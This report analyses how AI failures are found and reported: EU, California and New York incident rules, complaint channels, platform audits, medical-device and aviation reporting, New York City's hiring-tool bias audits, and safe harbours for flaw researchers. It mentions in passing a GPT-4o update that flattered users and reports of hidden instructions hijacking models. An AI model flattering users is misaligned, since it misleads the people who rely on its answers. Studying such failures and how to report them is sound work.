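New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version covered only incidents linked to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. New York gives developers 72 hours to report one to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

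These state laws would not have required reports on the faults that users found in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 and 2026. The flattering GPT-4o update, the misrouted requests and the lost reasoning in Claude Code did not involve stolen models, deception of the developer or a catastrophe. Under the EU rules, OpenAI might have had to report the flattery if it had learned that someone had stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's advice and become seriously ill. Neither state law requires an independent audit. Both laws are designed for rare disasters, so even with full compliance, most everyday failures would be caught only through customers' complaints and the company's voluntary monitoring.

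### Complaints to the authorities

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the supervising authority if they have grounds to believe someone has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account when it monitors the market, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

Complaints about some AI systems go to the AI Office. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* collects the complainant's name and contact details, the country and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential. Only people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer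 can use its separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

A complaint must allege a breach of the Act, so reporting that a system failed is not enough. If a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a drug, she may not know of any rule the provider has broken. She also cannot use the tool to complain that a company has neglected its duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, including its duty to report serious incidents. A company that builds products on another firm's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. But the firm it complains about can see the file when defending itself, PPC Land notes, so a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

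A successful complaint to the AI Office could have a much greater effect than a thumbs-down rating. The Office can use its powers after a complaint even before it opens a formal investigation. It can demand information, inspect a company's premises, appoint independent auditors and impose fines. If it decides that the company has broken the rules, it must publish the decision and name the company. The public could learn the outcome of a serious case, but not how many other people had complained about the same system.

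### Reports, audits and figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 combines user reports, independent audits and published metrics. It applies to online platforms, and its strictest rules are for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. These platforms use AI to remove posts and choose what people see.

If a platform removes a user's post, it must generally give a reason and allow the user at least six months to complain free of charge. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must not use software alone to decide complaints.

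The largest platforms must also publish a report on their moderation every six months, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. This breakdown could reveal a gap like the one between the insurer's English and Spanish answers. But platforms can measure accuracy in different ways. If software removes a million posts, users challenge 50,000 of the removals and the platform restores 20,000 posts, the platform could report an error rate of 2%, even though nobody has checked the other 950,000 removals. Checking a random sample of all the removals would give a better estimate.

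Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether each of these platforms complies with the law. The platform pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the authorities get the full report. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or to justify not doing so.

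A platform therefore cannot refuse an audit, as an AI developer usually can, but it still chooses its auditor. The audit covers compliance, so it may not reveal how often the AI is wrong. An auditor could find that a platform has a proper complaints procedure and publishes its reports on time, even if its software wrongly removes many posts.

The table compares the reporting duties. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report at regular intervals, even if nobody has noticed a failure.

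| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | No incident reports |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Provider | Serious incident | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No incident reports |
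| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in imminent danger | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No individual incident reports |
| Digital Services Act | Largest platforms | Regular date | Every six months; audit every year | The public and authorities | Moderation figures and an edited audit report |

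### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for decades. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report serious problems, while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues credit the FDA's reporting systems with helping to identify unsafe products and prompt recalls.

The system seems to work less well for AI. In 2025 Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on AI devices, using a list of roughly 950 that had reached the market. The reports were concentrated in a few products, and many lacked important information. Babic and colleagues concluded that the system was inadequate for judging whether AI devices were safe and effective.

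Like other raw counts, these depend on how widely hospitals use each product and how conscientiously its manufacturer reports. Failures of AI devices can also be harder to notice than mechanical ones. When an infusion pump stops, a nurse can see it and an engineer can take the pump apart. When a program misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and a doctor who finds the tumour a year later may not know that a program had analysed the scan.

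A legal duty also does not guarantee that people will report the failures they notice, as the four Swiss hospitals showed. Mandatory reporting is easier to enforce when a failure leaves evidence that others can check, as a car crash does.

The results also depend on who analyses the reports. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership established in 1998 in which academic researchers investigated possible side effects of medicines. They found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed, and did so faster than the FDA alone. Their work led to new warnings on labels. An AI regulator with few technical staff could similarly share its reports with university researchers.

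### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a way to learn about mistakes that may be known only to the person who made them. Suppose a confusing instruction leads a US pilot to stray from her assigned altitude, but she meets no other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, could suspend her licence if she reports the mistake, but if she stays silent, the same instruction may mislead other pilots.

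The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets a pilot report her own mistake to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power over her licence. NASA removes identifying details before sharing reports. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the mistake some other way, such as from an air traffic controller, her report can protect her from a suspension. She therefore has a reason to report even if she thinks the mistake might go unnoticed. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

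Gailmard and colleagues say that this approach has significantly improved the safety culture of aviation, but their evidence is a report by the programme's own director, not an independent assessment. The pilots' reports, like other voluntary reports, do not show how often failures occur. They do help explain why mistakes happen, since a pilot can describe what she misread or misheard.

A hospital could use the same idea for AI scribes. A doctor who signed a note with the wrong dose might hesitate to tell her employer but tell a neutral organisation that would remove her name and look for similar errors at other hospitals. Her report could be especially valuable if she caught the mistake before the patient took the drug, because EU incident laws would not require anyone to report a near miss.

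### A proposal for reporting AI failures

Gailmard and colleagues want a national system in the US for reporting harm from AI. They argue mainly that regulators know much less about AI failures than companies do, and have too little money to catch up by inspecting every system. They note that the US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone. If companies had to report harmful events, regulators could find out which risks were real before writing detailed rules.

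One proposal would require the companies that develop the main AI models to report a short list of severe events, because these companies know most about how the models work and fail. Deployers and users could report voluntarily. Regulators would regularly review the list, much as California legislators have amended the state's data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as fingerprints and other biometric data.

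Gailmard and colleagues would also send reports to existing agencies where possible. For example, those about an AI medical device would go to the FDA, and those about AI in aircraft to the aviation system. A central office could help the agencies share what they receive. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a summary of a policy brief by three of the same researchers, adds that governments could build the reporting system gradually, without a large new agency.

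They see an advantage in having an actual event trigger each report, because the company then has less discretion than when it describes its own risks to investors. This is true of a death that the police and newspapers already know about. In less obvious cases, the company still decides whether its system caused the harm and whether the harm was severe enough to report.

They also acknowledge that reports are little help in judging the size of a risk unless the number of uses is known. A simple remedy would be to require that number along with the reports.

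Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, supported the idea of a reporting system a few months before California passed SB 53. They argued that it would help the state see where existing agencies could already act and where they needed new powers. Their support is not fully independent, because two of the researchers behind the proposal, Gailmard and Spence, helped write the report and a third, Ho, was a senior adviser.

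### Burden, secrecy and liability

Some researchers want a much broader duty. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal to make companies report every incident, however minor, as well as near misses. Its supporters argue that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total. This argument applies to the insurer's chatbot, which had 4,000 faulty conversations in a quarter, most of them involving minor mistakes.

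But all those reports would take time to write and read. In the Swiss drug study, researchers took a median of eight minutes to compile and send each one. At that speed, the insurer would spend about 533 hours a quarter reporting its 4,000 conversations. An official who spent five minutes on each report would need another 333 hours, for this one chatbot. A broad duty to report would also be hardest on small firms and on companies that look carefully for their own mistakes. It would make more sense to require individual reports of severe harm and a regular count of minor failures, along with the number of times the system was used.

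Companies also worry about confidentiality, since a report may contain a trade secret, a security flaw that others could exploit, or a patient's private conversation. These concerns justify editing reports but are weak reasons to publish nothing. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access, though in some cases only to summaries or anonymous reports. Researchers have searched the FDA's public database of drug reactions for previously unnoticed interactions between medicines. Outsiders will be able to do the same with the EU's incident reports only if the authorities choose to release them. A yearly table of incidents by type of system and harm would reveal little confidential information.

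A company may fear that its report will be used as evidence against it. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Companies still get less protection than pilots do, since a regulator or an injured person might use the facts in the report against them. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct.

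The comparison with pilots supports only part of that suggestion. A pilot who reports a momentary mistake has earned nothing from it, whereas a developer may have made money from a faulty product for months. If reporting the fault protected the developer from lawsuits, the public would be better informed, but injured customers would lose the chance to claim compensation. A fairer arrangement would reduce fines for companies that report promptly, penalise those that hide incidents, and let victims claim compensation.

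## New York City's hiring law: published audits enforced by complaints

New York City's Local Law 144 combines all three tools. An employer that uses certain software to choose among job applicants must have it independently audited every year, publish figures from the audit and tell applicants about the software. The city relies mainly on complaints to find employers that break these rules. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society.

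The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as a program that scores CVs or recommends whom to interview. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it and set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer may not use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on the jobs pages of its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, through its website, the job advertisement, post or email.

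An employer can keep using a tool after a bad audit. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law requires no specific action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The fine for violating the law is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, according to the law's text on intro.nyc.

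### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%). The women's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

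The ratio of 0.6 does not show whether the tool chose the right people. If exactly 100 of the men and 60 of the women were qualified, a perfect tool would have a ratio of 0.6. A tool that ignored the applications and picked names at random would have a ratio close to 1. For this reason, one commenter in the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that ratios alone would give "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results".

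Auditors have to calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but not for age or disability. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could therefore pass with good ratios.

Ratios for small groups can also change a lot by chance. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 52.2% of white men, the highest rate, and 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41.2%). Their ratio is 0.79, just under four-fifths. Selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group this small (less than 2% of the data), but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. The example also leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race was unknown, almost 9% of the total.

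Employers that use the same tool can share an audit based on their combined data. This is cheaper, but it can hide a problem at one employer. If the employer in the first example pooled its 400 applicants with 19,600 from companies where the tool advanced half of each sex, every company in the pool could publish a ratio of 0.99 for women.

### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not apply for any jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

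| Employers | Number | Published audits | Published notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. There may be more notices, because the students could not see those that employers emailed to applicants. The researchers drew their sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, but they also included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, so the 5% share with audits may be too high for the city's employers in general.

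A missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law. The employer might use no hiring tool, or one that the law does not cover. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit but be hiding it, or have posted it where the students did not look. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The 18 audits would mean that 90% of the employers covered by the law had published one if 20 of the 391 used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did.

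Employers also have much freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a program if its score counts for 40% of a company's decision about whom to interview, and a recruiter's rating and work experience count for 30% each. It does not cover the same program if the score and the recruiter's rating count for 40% each and the company never uses the score to overrule anything. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check.

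Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the auditing business told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*) that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

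An employer with a bad audit has a financial reason to hide it. Fines of $1,500 a day for a continuing violation would total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would give plaintiffs some of their evidence. As with voluntary metrics, the published figures are therefore likely to make the tools look fairer than they are.

The risk of federal action may have fallen since the study. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the civil rights protection that covers unintentional discrimination of this kind. Burrows used to chair the federal agency that enforces that protection. Employers still have to consider private lawsuits.

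The researchers found that none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The employer does not have to offer a human review to an applicant who objects to the tool, unless another law requires it. It also does not have to publish ratios for its human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years.

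The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's hotline, 12 times, and only three calls reached the department. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), operators sent eight callers to the state labor department and told one to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

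The hotline explains only a small part of why there were so few complaints. If it lost three-quarters of them, the two that arrived would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Most people who might have complained must never have called.

The employers that disclose least are the least likely to draw a complaint, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software screened her. The law requires employers to send a notice, but an applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to know she has reason to complain. She is also unlikely to know the tool's name and type, which the department asks for in a complaint. Even if she learns about the tool some other way and finds no audit on the employer's website, she can't tell whether the employer had to publish one.

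The department had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are only potential violations, but the gap suggests the department would have missed many faults even in audits that were easy to find. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could have identified an employer that had published nothing.

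The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Limited resources are a fair reason to rely on complaints, but the lack of evidence means little when so few people could have complained and the hotline misdirected most of the test calls.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to monitor whether companies renewed their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

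According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's staff concluded instead that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

### What employers object to

Lawyers for employers opposed the law from the start. In *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti predicted that it would make many hiring tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. An employer must arrange a new audit every year and is responsible for it, even though the vendor usually controls the model and its training data. The city can regulate employers in New York but not vendors based elsewhere.

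Employers also complained that they could not tell which tools the law covered. One commenter on the draft rules asked about a score based 90% on a multiple-choice test and 10% on machine learning. After interviewing 16 experts and practitioners, Groves and colleagues also concluded that the law failed to define key terms clearly.

Another difficulty is that some employers do not collect applicants' sex and race, which an auditor needs to calculate the ratios. The city does not let auditors guess them, for example from applicants' names. An employer without enough real data can use test data instead, and the city requires only an explanation of where it came from. An audit might therefore show that a tool treats invented applicants fairly without showing how it treats real ones.

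The employers' strongest complaint is that the law can penalise companies for being honest. A company that admits the law covers it has to pay for an audit and may have to publish evidence against itself. A competitor that uses the same tool but declares itself exempt publishes nothing and runs little risk of a fine. Still, the law has changed at least one company's behaviour. That company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

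### Changes in 2026

Since the Comptroller's review, the department has gained Sam Levine as its new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations that rely on data, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before the city council's AI hearing in October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

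These changes make it easier for the department to look for violations without waiting for complaints, but they are not evidence that it is doing so. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement of Local Law 144 as a possibility if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

Connecticut will instead require employers, from October 2027, to tell applicants about such tools, including each tool's trade name and the kinds of personal data it analyses, but it will not require a bias audit. Cunningham and Witt report that courts may consider tests for bias when they decide discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but they will have no duty to publish bad results. Applicants will know more about the software used to assess them, but may have no figures for comparing different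 employers' tools.

*Null Compliance* recommends that New York keep the audits but cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. This would settle most arguments about which tools the law covers. The paper also recommends that employers publish their audits in a common repository, which would make them easier to find and compare. A missing entry could still mean that the employer used no tool, so the city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses one. A false declaration would be a clear violation, and the company's recruiters could report it because they know what software they use.

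## How reports, audits and metrics can be used together

New York City's hiring law relies on complaints, audits and published figures, but the city rarely used one to check another. Such checks matter because each method misses failures that another would reveal.

### Four failures and three tools

Suppose a chatbot is used a million times a day and draws about 300 complaints a day on all subjects. Suppose also that 1% of people who get a garbled or dangerous answer report it. Each quarter, the developer checks 1,000 random answers for a list of known faults, including flattery, and publishes the results. Each year, an outside auditor reads 10,000 random answers from the past 12 months. The table shows three invented failures of this chatbot and one of a hiring program. The hiring program's auditor compares 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

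| Failure | User reports | Yearly audit | Published figure | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update garbles 2% of answers for three days | 200 extra complaints a day | One or two garbled answers, perhaps months later | About 0.07% of the quarter's answers | Users, within a day |
| A hiring program advances 50% of one group and 40% of an equally qualified group | Almost none | A gap of 10 percentage points, give or take 4 | An impact ratio of 0.8, if the employer publishes it | The auditor |
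| The chatbot gives a dangerous medical answer once in 100,000 uses | One every ten days | A 10% chance of finding even one | Almost certainly 0% | Probably a user |
| Flattery rises from 5% to 15% of answers over six months | Few complaints, more thumbs-up | A clear result, up to a year late | 5%, then 10%, then 15% | Whoever compiles the quarterly figure |

Users can easily recognise garbled text, and 200 extra complaints stand out against the usual 300. From the complaints, the developer could learn when the fault began and what it looks like, but not what share of answers it affects. Once it knew what to search for, it could use its logs to work out the same day that the share was 2%.

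Rejected applicants see only their own results, so an auditor has to compare the groups' results to find the hiring program's fault. The auditor also has to check that the groups are equally qualified.

The dangerous medical answer is so rare that neither random sample is likely to include it. A single report can prove that the failure happens, but not how often. The delay shown in the table is probably too short, since many people who ask a medical question cannot tell that the answer is dangerous. If only one in 1,000 people who received such an answer reported it, the first report would arrive after about 100 days on average.

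The quarterly figure shows the flattery only because the developer had already decided to measure flattery. A user satisfaction score would probably have improved, as in OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update.

### From one report to a failure rate

A report can make an audit much cheaper. Suppose a user complains that the chatbot recommended a dangerous combination of two drugs. An auditor with access to the logs finds that 1,000 conversations a day, or 0.1% of uses, mention both drugs. She reads 2,000 of them and finds 20 dangerous answers, or 1%. The failure rate among all uses is therefore at least

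0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Accounting only for chance, the 95% range for the rate is about 0.6 to 1.5 per 100,000. Reviewing the 2,000 conversations at five minutes each takes her about 167 hours, compared with about 25,000 hours for the earlier random sample. The estimated rate is a minimum because she did not look for the same mistake with other drugs.

### Using an audit to calibrate reports

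An audit can also supply the missing reporting rate. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random uses of a system and finds ten failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.1%, with a 95% range of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The system has 1,000,000 uses a day and draws two reports a day about failures of this kind, so

reporting rate = 2 / (1,000,000 × 0.001) = 0.2%.

| | Failure rate | Failures per day | Reporting rate | Failures per report |
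|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.048% | 480 | 0.42% | 240 |
| Best estimate | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 500 |
| High end of the range | 0.184% | 1,840 | 0.11% | 920 |

If reports later rise to six a day, the best estimate is 3,000 failures a day, or 0.3% of uses, with a range of about 0.14% to 0.55%. The company can be more confident that failures have tripled than that they have reached 0.3%, because an error in the audit changes the estimates before and after the rise by the same proportion.

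These ranges treat the number of reports as exact. Six reports in one day could be a fluke, so the company should use averages over longer periods. After 100 days at two a day, it would have about 200 reports, with a margin of error of about 14%. Staff also have to discard mistaken reports and count only the kinds of failure that the auditor counted.

Estimating failures by scaling up the number of reports works only while people's reporting habits stay the same. If two reports a day correspond to 1,000 failures, and a new report button raises reports to ten a day, the calculation gives 5,000 failures even if there are still 1,000. News coverage of a fault could have the same effect. New users could push the estimate either way, because they may be more or less likely to notice or report a mistake.

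A change in the kind of failure is harder to detect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 600 of the 1,000 daily failures are too subtle for anyone to report. If these double to 1,200, the company still gets two reports a day and still estimates a failure rate of 0.1%, although the true rate is now 0.16%. A second audit of the same size would probably find about 16 failures instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the increase reliably, the company would need a larger sample, or one concentrated on the uses where subtle failures are most likely.

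Reporting rates differ between groups and problems, so a company would ideally estimate each rate separately, but ten failures are too few to divide up. An audit of that size is best used to estimate the overall reporting rate, and the company should repeat it after any large change to the product, its users or how they report problems.

### Comments that start an investigation

Canvas Medical has built a process that connects users' comments to repairs and tests. It sells electronic health record software with an AI scribe, Hyperscribe, which turns the conversation in an appointment into entries in the patient's record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analyses 107 comments that clinicians typed during or after real appointments between September and December 2025. Staff linked each comment to a record of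 their investigation.

One clinician complained that the scribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient, his daughter. Engineers traced the error to one step in the software, where the instructions were vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to speech recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart, and comments about such mix-ups fell to two.

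Canvas also tests each new version before release on 823 cases, most from real appointments, using scoring criteria written by clinicians. The comments revealed problems that this test could not. For example, clinicians could not stop a recording while it was paused, so the team redesigned the controls. The test, in turn, can show whether a fix has made something else worse.

The median test score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions. But the first four versions, which included changes to the instructions and the output format, all scored 83% or 84%. The improvement came when Canvas switched to newer underlying models. The comments helped engineers fix particular faults, but the test gives little evidence that those fixes made the notes much better overall.

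Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the process works. They may be right, but the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Readers also cannot calculate how often the scribe failed without knowing the number of appointments. Some dissatisfied clinicians may have stopped commenting, and the researchers acknowledge that enthusiastic early users may be over-represented.

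The published results leave out what happened to most complaints. They list only 19 outcomes: six improvements, seven explanations to customers of how the product works, four requests for customisation and two for new features. As an example of a problem that needed longer investigation, the researchers cite the mixing of data between patients, which is serious and had an unclear cause.

Canvas employs four of the nine researchers and presumably pays for the process. Building and running the tests took about $25,000 of computing and 919 hours of clinicians' time. Canvas can fix its own product, but a clinic that wants a fix can only complain or threaten to leave. An independent audit of a random sample of notes would provide the missing failure rate, which Canvas could use to calibrate the comments.

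### Protecting outsiders who look for flaws

People who deliberately search for faults in AI systems may risk a lawsuit or a banned account. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues for a standard form for reporting flaws and a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. They also propose a coordination centre to pass reports on, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

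Longpre (2025) said in an April talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, that people who found a flaw usually told nobody, emailed one company or posted it on social media. Researchers who found conventional security holes already had legal protection and could earn money, and Google had paid them $12 million in the previous year. For most other AI flaws, researchers got neither protection nor payment.

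Companies' policies later in 2025 showed a similar divide. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sold AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that addressed AI flaws usually accepted reports of stolen models (90%) and of hidden instructions that hijack a model (71%). Fewer accepted reports of harmful output (45%) or invented facts (17%). Yet most of the public incidents that the paper linked to these companies involved harmful content, so the policies often excluded the failures that the public was most likely to encounter.

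Legal protection and payment for outside researchers have since become somewhat more common. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which organisations can adopt. CyberScoop compares it to a US Justice Department decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. A company's promise is narrower, because it cannot stop anyone else from suing. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems and abuse risks that do not count as security flaws.

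A standard reporting form now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name to identify the AI system. Developers said they also needed the version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model, such as through an app or another company's product. These details could help an engineer connect complaints that seem to contradict each other, like those made during Claude's overlapping bugs.

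Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a form with six required questions. The form prepares one report for several developers, security bodies and incident databases. Without it, a researcher might spend a day or more telling a dozen organisations about the same flaw, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

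At its launch in July, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Researchers could download their reports and send them to other organisations themselves. Companies pay bounties for the flaws they choose to accept, while other researchers often work unpaid. Receiving a report on a standard form does not oblige a company to fix the flaw. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that bug bounties also tend to deal with reports one at a time. A database that combined the reports could show whether the same fault kept returning, but the coordination centre that might run one is still mostly a plan.

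### Data that users donate

Users can also give researchers a record of what a system did, which helps them compare the number of reports with total use. Between July 2020 and May 2021, the browser extension used in Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* collected 3,362 reports of regretted videos from 1,662 people. About 35,000 more people installed it without reporting anything, and their data helped Mozilla work out how many videos the volunteers had watched.

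Mozilla could therefore calculate that volunteers reported 11.0 regrets per 10,000 videos in countries where English is the main language and 17.5 elsewhere. People outside English-speaking countries may have seen more bad videos or been more willing to report them. To explain the whole gap, they would have to be 1.6 times as likely to report a bad video. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is better evidence of a problem with recommendations than their 71% share of reports, which could just reflect how much people rely on them.

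Mozilla then used donated data to test the remedy YouTube offered. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) examined whether controls such as the "dislike" button affected later recommendations, using data from 22,722 volunteers on about 568 million recommended videos. It found the controls largely ineffective, as Fortune reported in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want* (2022). The audit was independent, and Mozilla did not need YouTube's permission to gather the data.

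Mozilla had the money and staff to run both studies but no power to make YouTube change. It also could not find out how many of the regretted videos' views came from recommendations, because YouTube would not release the figure. Mozilla asked legislators to require more disclosure.

FairFare, the project that gathered rideshare drivers' pay data, began with a Colorado union that had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some of the union's organisers thought legislators had found the companies more convincing because the companies could cite internal data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers worked with the union to measure Uber's "take rate", the share of a fare that the company keeps.

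The researchers first suggested asking passengers to scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger's complaint could get them removed from the app. The team instead used Argyle, a commercial service that can retrieve a driver's pay records with the driver's consent, and checked its data against several of their own rides.

The 45 drivers recruited by the union supplied records of 76,625 rides, on which Uber's overall take rate was 30%. Participants guessed on average that Uber kept 55% of their fares, but the records showed that it had kept 33%. That was still more than the 21% they considered fair. The average was less useful in the campaign than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more.

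In June 2024, Colorado's governor signed a transparency bill that requires rideshare companies to show both driver and passenger what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers said the data had helped them negotiate, but Calacci and colleagues could not trace any phrase in the law to the data. Their evidence comes from an interview with two organisers who wanted to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was also a part-time organiser for the union.

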